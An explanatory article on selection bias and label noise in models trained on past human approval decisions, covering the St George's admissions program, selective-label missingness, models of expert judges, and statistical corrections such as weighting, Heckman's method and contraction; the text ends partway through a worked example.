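# Selection bias and label noise in models trained on past human approval decisions

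## What a record of past approvals contains

Selection bias is the error that arises when a sample differs systematically from the population it stands for. Label noise is any difference between the labels in a data set and the correct ones. Both occur in models that learn from past human approval decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, release a defendant, interview an applicant, merge code or rate a chatbot's answer as good. Each label in such a record is a person's judgement of the case. The later outcome is usually recorded only for approved cases, because a bank, for example, cannot observe the repayment of a loan it never made. Researchers call outcomes with this gap *selective labels*. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from laboratory testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

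A developer who trains a model on a record of past approvals generally wants it to predict outcomes. The model may instead learn to predict what the reviewers would decide, or learn about outcomes only among the kind of cases they approved. The difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data come from the decision system the developer hopes to improve. Models of this kind already inform many decisions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions where judges consult risk assessment tools when deciding on pretrial release.

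### A program that copied its selectors

An early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s the school interviewed roughly a quarter of its applicants and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed, so most refusals happened on paper. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an admissions assessor, wrote a program to take over this first reading, both to save work and to remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, he analysed how the staff made their choices, wrote rules that reproduced them, and modified the rules until, by 1979, the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection.

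The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, learned this in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier recalls asking the administrator to enter one application twice. It scored 19 when the applicant was entered as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 when the applicant was entered as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that dealt with breaches of Britain's race relations law.

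Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records that the Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988 and that the school accepted the allegations as proven. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the Commission found that applicants had 15 points taken off for a non-European name and 3 points, on average, for being a woman. On the screen that Collier saw, these points must have been added, since a higher score was worse. Together they equal the 18-point gap between his two entries.

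Sixty people is only 3% of the applicants, but the school interviewed perhaps 500 a year, so the penalties may have decided the equivalent of one interview in eight. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced what the school's selection already contained. The school trusted the program because it closely matched the panel's decisions, and that match is how the panel's prejudice got into it.

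The editorial calls the 90–95% figure a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum reports it as how often the program and panel agreed, which is a different measure. If the figure measures agreement about who should get an interview, a program that rejected everyone would have scored about 75%. Either way, it measures how closely the program matched the panel, not how well students later did in their exams or on the wards.

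There was some evidence that the panel's judgements did not match applicants' later exam results. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants had come in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Many non-white students therefore got their places on grades after the ordinary round had passed them over. These percentages are only suggestive, because they don't show how many of the students St George's itself had turned down earlier. Younge uses them to explain why the school did not recognise that it had a problem. Its student body looked diverse, and by the editorial's figures more so than most, with non-European names making up 12% of its students, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Some staff did notice. According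 to Collier, the administrator he met at the screen had raised concerns in 1984 and been told by a line manager to keep the matter confidential.

### The parts of the record

Franglen's program learned from the panel's gradings, which are easily mistaken for facts about the applicants. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five things involved in such decisions. *Recorded features* (X) are the information on file that a model can use. *Unrecorded information* (Z) is what the decision-maker saw and used but nobody entered. The *decision* (D) is the yes or no. The *outcome* (Y) is what later happened and was recorded, and the *intended outcome* is what the decision-maker cared about. These last two often differ. A lender cares about creditworthiness but has data on defaults; a court cares about reoffending but has data on re-arrests; an employer cares about job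 performance but has supervisors' reviews.

The child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides a real record with all five parts. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses 83,311 referrals to the hotline from 2010 to 2014. The recorded features were more than 800 variables on the child and the adults around them, including past contact with the county's prison and welfare services. The decision was whether the call worker "screened in" the case for investigation. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days, which the county knew only for screened-in cases. Call workers can also use information that the variables leave out, such as what a caller said and how they said it. The intended outcome is broader than placement, since call workers also weigh other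 risks and harms to the child.

This record, like most, contains a decision for every case but not an outcome for every case. This makes it tempting to train a model to predict the call workers' decisions rather than what happens to the children, because only the decisions provide a complete set of labels and an ordinary test of accuracy.

In a record of past approvals, the recorded features can depend on the decision. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, found this in the public files of LendingClub, an American online lender. The loan amount for a rejected application was the sum the applicant had requested, but for an issued loan it was sometimes a smaller sum because the credit department had reduced it. A model comparing loan amounts between the two groups would therefore partly be measuring this difference in recording.

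The other trap is that missing outcomes may be stored as zeros. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) follows a common convention and writes the observed label as the decision, coded 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, multiplied by the true outcome. Every rejected case therefore has a label of zero. This is harmless if the analyst keeps track of the decision column, but otherwise the analyst will mistake the zeros for real outcomes. In lending data, rejected applicants would then look like defaulters if 1 stands for repayment, or like borrowers who paid in full if 1 stands for default.

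### Why an outcome is missing

Whether the approved cases are a guide to the rejected ones depends on how the decision-makers chose between them. Statisticians distinguish three situations, which *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) applies to lending. In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approved the loan and so saw the outcome.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when approval has nothing to do with the applicant: P(D | X, Y) = P(D). This would be true if a lender approved loans by lottery, and its approved borrowers would then be a representative sample of all applicants. Lenders don't normally do this, but a few have approved a batch of loans at random as an experiment, and Kozodoi and colleagues used data from one such batch.

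Outcomes are *missing at random* when approval depends on the recorded features and nothing else related to repayment: P(D | X, Y) = P(D | X). Despite the name, approval need not be random. The standard example is a lender that always follows the same scorecard, a formula that turns the application form into a score. Two applicants with the same form get the same decision, so the lender has not picked out the better risks among people with that form.

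Outcomes are *missing not at random* when, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is missing still depends on the outcome itself: P(D | X, Y) ≠ P(D | X). This happens when staff overrule the scorecard because of something that isn't in the file. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, an employee turns down an applicant with a good score because of a County Court Judgment, an English court's order to pay a debt. If the file has no column for such judgments, approved applicants are safer than rejected applicants with the same recorded features, and the difference can't be measured from the data.

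The kind of missingness therefore depends on what the file records as well as on how the decisions were made. Suppose a lender followed its scorecard exactly for years, and a new privacy rule then forbids it to keep one of the features the scorecard used. The old decisions haven't changed, but the missing outcomes are now missing not at random, because the file no longer contains part of the reason for each decision. It is also hard to tell from the data alone whether outcomes are missing at random, because the test would need the missing information.

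Even when outcomes are missing at random, a model needs at least some approved cases of every sort it will have to judge, a condition that statisticians call *overlap* or *positivity*. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that approval records seldom meet it, because the cases whose outcomes stay hidden are often the ones on which all decision-makers agree. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so there may be no released murder defendants to learn from. LendingClub's minimum credit score in 2012 was 660. Mansouri counts 180,903 applications below that score that year, 46% of the total, none of which led to a loan. A model trained on LendingClub's loans can only extrapolate to those applicants from people with higher scores.

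### One file, three predictions

A small example shows how much the choice of training data matters. Suppose a thousand people apply for a loan, and their forms all show the same income, debts and credit score. Five hundred of them have steady jobs, which the loan officer learns in conversation but the form doesn't record. Of the applicants with steady jobs, 90% would repay, compared with 50% of the others. The officer approves the 500 with steady jobs and rejects the rest. If everyone had received a loan, 450 + 250 = 700 would have repaid, so the true repayment rate for applicants with this form is 70%.

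These outcomes are missing not at random. Given the recorded features, every applicant had a 50% chance of approval, but the officer approved 450 of the 700 people who would repay (64%) and only 50 of the 300 who would default (17%).

A developer who knows only what is in the file has three obvious ways to train a model on it. The table shows the prediction each produces for an applicant with this form. The last column repeats the arithmetic on a real record, the 2012 LendingClub data in Mansouri, which has 390,644 applications and 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 ended in default.

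| What the model learns from | Prediction for the 1,000 applicants | Same calculation, LendingClub 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, on all cases | 50% approved | 13.7% approved |
| The outcome, on approved cases only | 90% repay | 83.8% repay |
| The outcome, with every rejection counted as a failure | 45% repay | 11.4% repay |
| True repayment rate | 70% | unknown |

With a million such applicants, the three models would still give 50%, 90% and 45%, not the true repayment rate of 70%. The record is not enough to identify the true rate, because it would look the same whether none or all of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The true rate would be 45% if none would have and 95% if all would have. For LendingClub, the corresponding limits are 11.4% and 97.8%.

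These errors matter when the lender acts on the predictions. Suppose it breaks even when 80% of its borrowers repay. The model that learned from approved cases predicts 90%, so the lender approves all 1,000 applicants and gets 300 defaults, compared with the officer's 50. The model that counted rejections as failures predicts 45%, so the lender rejects everyone, including the 450 steady applicants who would have repaid. The model of the officer's decisions reproduces how often the officer approved applicants but not why, so it can do no better than approve half of them at random, which yields 350 repaid loans out of 500 instead of the officer's 450.

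Training on approved cases alone is common enough that *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it the "naive solution". De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the developer wants P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome for a person with these features, but the model estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance for an approved person with these features. The usual test, on approved loans held back from training, does not reveal this error. When the model predicts a 90% chance of repayment, about 90% of those borrowers repay, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that, for this reason, testing on accepted applicants overstates how well a scorecard will perform.

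Counting rejections as failures sounds cruder, but De-Arteaga and colleagues use a limited version of it, filling in a negative outcome only for cases that decision-makers almost never approve. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the underlying assumption that consistent rejection implies a bad outcome. This version would not fill in outcomes for the 1,000 applicants, because half of them were approved and the record therefore shows no consistent rejection.

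The example mixes two faults that need different repairs. The first is a *wrong label*, where the decision stands in for the outcome. The model trained on decisions has only this fault. Its data include all 1,000 applicants, but the labels record the officer's decisions rather than repayment. The second is a *skewed sample*, where outcomes are known only for approved applicants. The model trained on approved cases has correct labels, but its data omit the 500 rejected applicants. Counting rejections as failures restores those 500 to the sample but mislabels the 250 who would have repaid. These errors all run in the same direction, so they are label bias rather than random noise, and a model cannot average them out.

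The St George's file covered every applicant, but Franglen fitted his rules to the wrong label, the panel's opinion. Fitting them to the exam results of the school's own students would have fixed that problem but skewed the sample, because the applicants the panel had refused never sat exams there.

People who build and study such models have responded to these faults in four ways. Some keep the decision as the label because they think experienced decision-makers know things worth copying. Others train on outcomes and correct statistically for the cases nobody approved, which credit scorers call reject inference. A lender or a court can also approve some cases it would normally refuse, partly to see what happens, which is called exploration. Some researchers would change what gets measured, because even complete records are of limited use if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of the intended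 one.

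## The case for learning from the decisions themselves

People who decide the same kind of case for years usually follow some rule, even if they could not write it down, but they apply it unevenly, for example when they are tired or read an average application right after three weak ones. A model trained to predict their decisions from the file cannot reproduce these lapses, because nothing in the file predicts them. It applies the rule consistently, so it may be more accurate than the person it copies. Psychologists developed this argument in the 1960s and called the method *bootstrapping*. AI researchers have since found a related effect, in which a model outperforms the weaker supervisor that labelled its training data.

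Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. The centre seldom learns what happened to a caller, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes, and the psychologist's ratings are the only labels available. Goldberg proposed modelling the judge's ratings in such cases. Where good outcome data exist, he thought it better to fit a formula to them and ignore the judge.

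### The lens model equation

Whether the model beats the judge depends on what the judge is doing when they depart from their own rule. The *lens model equation*, which Goldberg took from work published in 1964, separates the two parts of a judge's accuracy:

judge's accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Accuracy here means the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. To get the other terms, the analyst fits two linear formulas (weighted sums of the recorded features), one to predict the outcomes and one to predict the judgements.

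- **Re** is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the outcomes. It measures how predictable the world is from the file.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the judge formula's predictions and the actual judgements. It would be 1 for someone who applied a fixed weighted sum every time. Moods and fatigue lower it, and so does any skill that a weighted sum cannot represent.
- **G** is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, or how closely the judge's rule resembles the best rule.
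- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge tends to depart from the rule in the right direction.

The model of the judge is the judge formula used on its own. It follows itself perfectly, so Rs becomes 1, the last square root becomes zero, and the accuracy is simply G·Re. Subtracting the judge's accuracy from this shows that the model is more accurate when

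G·Re·(1 − Rs) > C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from the rule, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains by doing so. If the departures are pure noise, C is zero, and the model is more accurate than the judge as long as the rule has any validity.

### Clinicians against models of themselves

Goldberg tested this on 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only the profiles and rated each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and checked both the ratings and the formula's predictions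 against the diagnoses. Clinicians believed that telling the two conditions apart depended on patterns across several scores, so the task looked unfavourable to linear formulas.

The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's had 0.31. The gain was small, but 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were built from. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% were still more accurate. A formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46, so modeling the psychologists gave only a small part of the gain possible from fitting the diagnoses.

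For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re was 0.46, Rs was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Varying C while holding the other three fixed shows how much the result depends on C.

| C | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of the model of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.08 (Goldberg's typical psychologist) | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

The second row gives 0.29 rather than the observed 0.28 because the terms are rounded averages over 29 people. The judge is as accurate as the model of the judge when C is only 0.13. When C is 0.50, the judge is more accurate than even the formula fitted to the outcomes.

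Goldberg's data contain one case beyond that line. He averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, and this composite judge scored 0.35, while its model scored 0.33. Averaging removed most of the inconsistency, raising Rs to 0.89, and C rose to 0.13. At that level of consistency, a C of about 0.09 is enough for the judge to match its model. Averaging many people's ratings cancels their separate lapses but keeps any useful patterns they share, whereas a linear model removes both the lapses and the patterns.

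C was small in this contest partly because Goldberg gave the psychologist and the formula the same 11 numbers, so C could only reflect patterns that a weighted sum misses. Most real decision-makers also have unrecorded information, and C includes its value too. The loan officer in the earlier example is the extreme case. All 1,000 forms were identical, so no formula could predict anything from them, and the officer's accuracy was all C. The correlation between approval and repayment is 0.44 for the officer and zero for the model of the officer. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, acknowledges that the contests between judges and formulas left out whatever a clinician might pick up in person, such as a feeling of liking or disliking the patient. Economists have since run a similar contest on bail decisions, where judges do see more than is in the file.

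Within those limits, the result has held up fairly well. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviewed 11 comparisons from psychology, education, personnel, marketing and finance. The model of the judge was more accurate than the judge in eight, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. He recommends using such models when outcome data are missing or poor, when judgements are unreliable, and when the judges have at least some skill.

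### What the judge contributes

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found the same effect in graduate admissions in 1971, but later came to doubt the usual explanation for it. He studied 111 students whom Oregon's psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated them on a five-point scale, with outstanding students at the top and those who had dropped out in academic difficulty at the bottom. For each student, Dawes had a Graduate Record Examination score, an undergraduate grade average and a measure of how selective their college was. He reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the later faculty ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the admissions committee's own ratings, 0.25 with the model of the committee and 0.38 with a regression on the outcomes.

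These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to measure the committee's accuracy, and a correlation measured on 23 people has a standard error of about 0.2. The sample also contains only people the committee had admitted, which narrows the range of its ratings and tends to lower their correlation with later outcomes. The committee may have been better at telling strong applicants from weak ones than the correlation of 0.19 suggests.

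In 1971 Dawes, like Goldberg, explained the model's advantage by saying that the committee applied valid principles poorly and the model extracted those principles. A year later he wrote, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build linear formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each weight in advance so that, for instance, a better examination score always counted in an applicant's favour. They made 10,000 such formulas for each of several data sets, and also tried weighting every feature equally. The table gives the correlations with the outcomes in four of the data sets.

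| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

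On average, the formulas with random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, or better, except in a laboratory task where people learned to value ellipses by their size, shape and shade. In that task, the models of the judges scored 0.89, while the random formulas and the judges themselves both scored 0.84. Formulas with equal weights beat the models of the judges every time.

The reason is that a weighted sum changes little when its weights change. If two features are unrelated, a formula that gives the first double weight has a correlation of 0.80 with one that gives the second double weight. When the features tend to rise together, as grades and test scores do, the correlation is even higher. Almost any set of weights with the right signs therefore produces much the same ranking. Dawes concluded that, at least in these studies, the model of the judge outperformed the judge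 because linear formulas in general beat unaided judgement, not because it had captured the judge's particular expertise.

This weakens the case for learning from decisions but does not eliminate it. People still chose the features and the direction in which each one counts. Dawes thought experts were good at knowing what to look for and bad at adding it up. But the researchers could supply the directions from general knowledge, without consulting any past decisions. A model of the judge is therefore most useful where nobody knows what to look for or which way it counts. It is also most dangerous when the judge has a direction wrong. At St George's, the panel counted a non-European name against an applicant, which a formula with random weights on exam grades alone could not have done.

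### Errors that judges share

Removing judges' inconsistency helps only if the rule they follow is sound. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model of several judges would also reproduce any misconception they shared. In a 1917 study that Armstrong describes, experienced corn judges rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to their ratings matched them closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The judges had put too much weight on the length of the ear.

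If the rule is bad enough, applying it consistently makes matters worse. Armstrong's example is academic peer review, where experiments have found that reviewers are biased against surprising new findings. He writes that researchers with such findings should hope reviewing stays unreliable, because then they may eventually get published.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), a study of résumé screening, extends this argument with a formal model in which inconsistency, which Goldberg had counted as pure loss, helps the learner. If a screener usually rejects a certain kind of applicant but occasionally lets one through for no particular reason, the record shows how such an applicant does. A perfectly consistent screener is the easiest to copy but leaves the least evidence about whether the rule is any good. The model implies that an algorithm can remove the bias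 in past decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise the algorithm will codify the bias or make it worse.

### Copying only where experts agree

One response is to trust the decisions selectively. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) uses the decision as the label where experts would consistently agree, and the outcome elsewhere. The method is meant for records like those of the Allegheny County child maltreatment hotline, in which only one call worker assessed each case, so nobody can measure agreement directly.

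1. Train a model on all cases to predict the decision from the recorded features, and calibrate it.
2. Keep the cases where the model is nearly certain. The researchers used a cut-off of 5%, which keeps cases with a predicted chance of approval below 5% or above 95%.
3. Check that this certainty does not come from one person's habits. A worker on the night shift may have handled nearly all the calls of some type, and the model would then be certain only about that worker. The researchers calculate how each prediction would shift if one worker's past cases counted slightly more in training, and repeat this for every worker. A case stays in the set if the influence is spread over several workers who mostly push the same way, or if no worker has any noticeable influence.
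4. Write a new label for every case in the set, equal to the decision. Outside the set, keep the recorded outcome as the label.
5. Train the final model on these combined labels.

Where experts always reject a kind of case, the method uses their decision as the label in place of the missing outcomes. Unrecorded information also matters less, because if the file alone predicts a decision with 95% certainty, information outside the file could rarely have changed it. In terms of the lens model equation, the method copies judges only where they hardly depart from their rule. The combined labels are an improvement if, within the chosen set, the decisions match the intended outcome better than the recorded outcomes do.

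De-Arteaga and colleagues first tested the method in simulations that combined real vital signs from emergency patients with invented decisions by 20 triage experts. In one scenario, the experts were very good at recognising need in patients who were over 65 or in pain, but wrongly turned away 72% of the younger, pain-free patients who would need hospital treatment. Each model's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random patient who needs priority above a random patient who does not, and guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on the decisions alone scored 0.43, one trained on hospitalisation scored 0.80, and one trained on the combined labels scored 0.86. However, the scenario built in the method's main assumption, because the simulated experts were nearly always right where they agreed.

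Other simulations dropped that assumption. When half the experts turned away every woman, the combined model still did slightly better than the outcome model (0.82 against 0.80). It also did slightly better when all the experts turned away 80% of the women who needed priority (0.81 against 0.80), because decisions about women were then too inconsistent to enter the set. When all the experts turned away every woman, the combined model fell to 0.60. The method filters out a prejudice that people apply most of the time but copies one that they apply without exception, which fits Cowgill's point about noise.

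De-Arteaga and colleagues say the data cannot show whether experts agree because they share an insight or because they share an error, since both produce the same record. They suggest comparing how often the model selects members of each group before and after adding the experts' decisions. In the simulation where every expert rejected every woman, women's selection rate relative to men's fell by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the simulations where the method worked. A shift that large is a reason to look closer, but a legitimate correction could also produce one.

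The test on real data used 46,544 referrals to the hotline, with placement outside the home again as the outcome label. The researchers used two other results of each investigation only for testing. These were whether the visiting social worker substantiated the allegation and whether the family was offered services. Among the quarter of investigated calls that each model ranked highest, the model of the call workers' decisions picked out many more substantiated cases and families offered services than the outcome model did, but it was much worse at picking out eventual placements. The combined model did considerably better than the outcome model on substantiation and services, and about as well on placement. Of the top-ranked quarter of all calls, 50% involved a Black child under the combined model and 49% under the outcome model, compared with 40% of calls overall.

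This is good evidence that call workers respond to risks that placement does not capture, but weaker evidence that they are right to do so. Child welfare staff decide on substantiation and services, so the test partly measures whether one group of professionals agrees with another. The test also covers only investigated calls, so it cannot check workers' judgement on the calls they consistently turned away, where the method relies on that judgement most.

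### Standards that nobody has written down

Dawes's result applies to files with a handful of numerical features that someone has already chosen. A software patch, patent application or scientific paper comes as text, and most of the difficulty is in choosing what to look at. In these cases, a model trained on past decisions may learn standards that reviewers apply but have never stated.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), Spangher, Huang and colleagues measured how much models can learn this way. Their data set, CreativePreferences, holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven fields, arranged into 42 prediction tasks. Many of the labels are accept-or-reject decisions that people made in their ordinary work, such as whether to merge code, grant a patent or accept a conference paper. Others are prizes, editors' selections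 and readers' votes.

For each task, the researchers compared a model limited to explicit criteria with one trained directly on the texts and the decisions. The criteria included checks that a program can run, such as whether a patch makes a failing test pass, and written standards that a language model scores, such as whether the accompanying message explains what changed and why. The researchers then calculated what share of the trained model's advantage over guessing the criteria could match. For readers' votes on short stories, the criteria reached an AUC of about 0.67 and the trained model 0.79, so the criteria matched roughly 57% of that advantage.

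For the acceptance of papers, the criteria the researchers found accounted for 61% of what the trained model could predict. The figure was generally 85% or more in code, mathematics, journalism and law, although some software tasks left as much as 28% unexplained. Adding criteria, improving their wording, and using stronger models to apply them did not close the gaps. The difference also affected which items ranked highest. When the two models chose different papers from the same group and one of the two had been accepted, the accepted paper was the trained model's choice about twice as often as the other model's.

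Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge. The criteria came from language models or existing online rubrics. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so an expert might have captured more. The researchers also removed signals they considered spurious, such as the time of a post, so the result depends partly on their view of what counts as quality.

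Even perfectly predicting a gatekeeper's decisions would not show that those decisions are right. Spangher and colleagues note that a merged patch reflects the maintainer's priorities as well as the quality of the code. An unwritten standard can also reflect fashion or prejudice as easily as expertise. In their results from a mathematics question site, automated checks of correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted, with an AUC of at most 0.55, while written criteria such as clarity and brevity reached about 0.65. The checks were crude, but a model trained on those acceptances could become very good at predicting which answers people will accept without becoming much better at identifying correct ones.

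## The case for learning from outcomes and correcting for selection

A model of the judge can use only what judges already know and reward. In Goldberg's comparison, a formula fitted to the actual diagnoses was much more accurate than the models of the psychologists. Many researchers prefer to pursue that larger gain by training models to predict outcomes, such as repayment or a missed court date, rather than decisions. They use the decisions only as evidence of how some cases came to have outcomes and others did not, which lets them treat the missing outcomes as a sampling problem that statistical methods might correct.

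Nobody observed how the rejected cases would have turned out, so every method of correcting for selection relies on an assumption about them. The methods differ mainly in what that assumption is and how easily it fails.

### Weighting the approved cases

The simplest repair lets approved cases stand in for similar cases that the decision-maker rejected. An analyst first estimates each case's chance of approval from the recorded features, which is an ordinary prediction problem because every case has a decision. Each approved case then counts in training with the weight

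w = 1 / P(D = 1 | X)

*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects for selection by weighting each approved applicant by one divided by their probability of approval. Suppose a lender receives 600 applications with high credit scores and 400 with low ones. It approves 540 of the high scorers and 40 of the low scorers, choosing by lottery within each group. If 90% of high scorers and 60% of low scorers repay, then 510 of the 580 borrowers repay, or 88%. Had the lender approved all 1,000 applicants, 78% would have repaid. Weighting recovers this figure because the 540 high-scoring borrowers count as 600 people and the 40 low-scoring borrowers, with a weight of 10 each, count as 400.

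The correction works here because the lottery makes outcomes missing at random within each group. It does not help with the 1,000 applicants who had identical forms, of whom the loan officer approved the 500 with steady jobs. Based on the file alone, each applicant had a 50% chance of approval, so every borrower gets a weight of 2 and the estimate stays at 90%, well above the true 70%.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* reports a similar failure with richer data. The researchers took 10,459 home loans with known repayment records, assigned them at random to ten simulated loan officers, and hid the outcomes of the loans those officers turned down. The officers' choices depended partly on a hidden variable, which the researchers built from the part of repayment that the recorded features could not predict. Models trained with weights to correct for selection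 were about as accurate as models trained with no correction.

Weighting has a second weakness, even if the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. If the lender had approved no low scorers, their chance of approval would be zero, so the weight would be undefined and there would be no borrower to apply it to. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this lack of overlap in most approval records.

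Very small chances of approval are nearly as much of a problem as zero chances. If the lender had approved four of the 400 low scorers, each of those four would have a weight of 100, and one extra default among them would lower the estimate for all 1,000 applicants by 10 percentage points. According to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, the variance of such estimates grows roughly in proportion to 1/η, where η is the smallest chance of approval. Sharp cut-offs, such as testing only patients who show a required symptom, push many chances towards zero.

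De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore applied weights only after filling in outcomes for the cases that decision-makers almost never approve. On the real child maltreatment hotline records, this made no visible difference to overall accuracy, probably because call workers confidently screened out few kinds of call. In a version with partly invented labels, where workers were right to screen out the calls they consistently refused, the model trained only on observed outcomes generalised badly to those calls, but testing on screened-in calls alone did not reveal the problem.

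### Heckman's correction

In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction meant for selection on unrecorded information. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, write his model as two equations, which in the terms of a loan are:

- The lender approves if X·γ + u > 0.
- The outcome is Y = X·β + e.

Here u stands for everything outside the file that affects the decision, and e for everything outside the file that affects the outcome. The model assumes that the two follow a joint normal distribution with some covariance c. If c is positive, the lender tends to approve people who are better risks than their forms suggest. The average outcome among approved applicants is then

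E(Y | X, D = 1) = X·β + c·λ(X·γ), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The λ term measures how much an approval reveals about u. It is about 0.2 for someone whose form gave them a 90% chance of approval, but 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance, because a person approved despite a poor form probably had something else in their favour.

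The correction takes two steps:

1. Fit the approval equation to all cases and calculate λ for each approved one.
2. Among the approved cases, regress the outcome on the recorded features and λ together. The coefficient on λ estimates c.

To predict outcomes for new applicants, the analyst uses X·β and leaves out the λ term, which removes the advantage that came from selection.

But λ is itself calculated from X, and over much of its range it is close to a straight line, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of selection from the direct effect of the features. It can do so only through the exact curve of λ, which comes from the assumption of normality, not from the data. Balachandar and her co-authors note that without further constraints the model is only "weakly identified". With the 1,000 identical forms, λ has the same value for everybody, so the method cannot separate selection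 from the average repayment rate at all.

Analysts therefore look for a variable that affects approval but has no other connection with the outcome. A branch's monthly lending target might qualify if it changes how many loans the branch grants but not who applies or how borrowers later behave. Applicants with the same form would then have different values of λ, and analysts could estimate c from any difference in their average repayment. If the target is connected with repayment in some other way, perhaps because branches raise their targets in good times, the correction will wrongly attribute that connection to selection.

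Balachandar and colleagues report that models of this kind are harder to fit when the outcome is binary, as with default, and that without constraints they may fail to recover the right values.

### Judges of different leniency

In many organisations, the best candidate for such a variable is who decided the case. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, which judge hears a case affects whether the defendant goes free but is unrelated to how risky the defendant is.

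In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to compare models with human decision-makers on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. Their method, *contraction*, starts with the people whom the most lenient judge released and removes people from that group until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. In the following example, a failure is a released defendant who does not return to court.

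1. Choose the most lenient judge, who heard 100 cases and released 90 defendants, of whom 18 failed.
2. Have the model rank those 90 defendants by risk.
3. Choose a stricter judge for comparison, who releases 70 defendants in every 100 cases. The lenient judge has already detained 10, so the model must detain 20 more to reach the same rate.
4. Remove the 20 defendants whom the model ranks as riskiest. Ten of them had failed.
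5. Count the failures among the 70 who remain. There are 8, or 8 per 100 cases heard.
6. Compare this with the stricter judge's actual failures per 100 cases.

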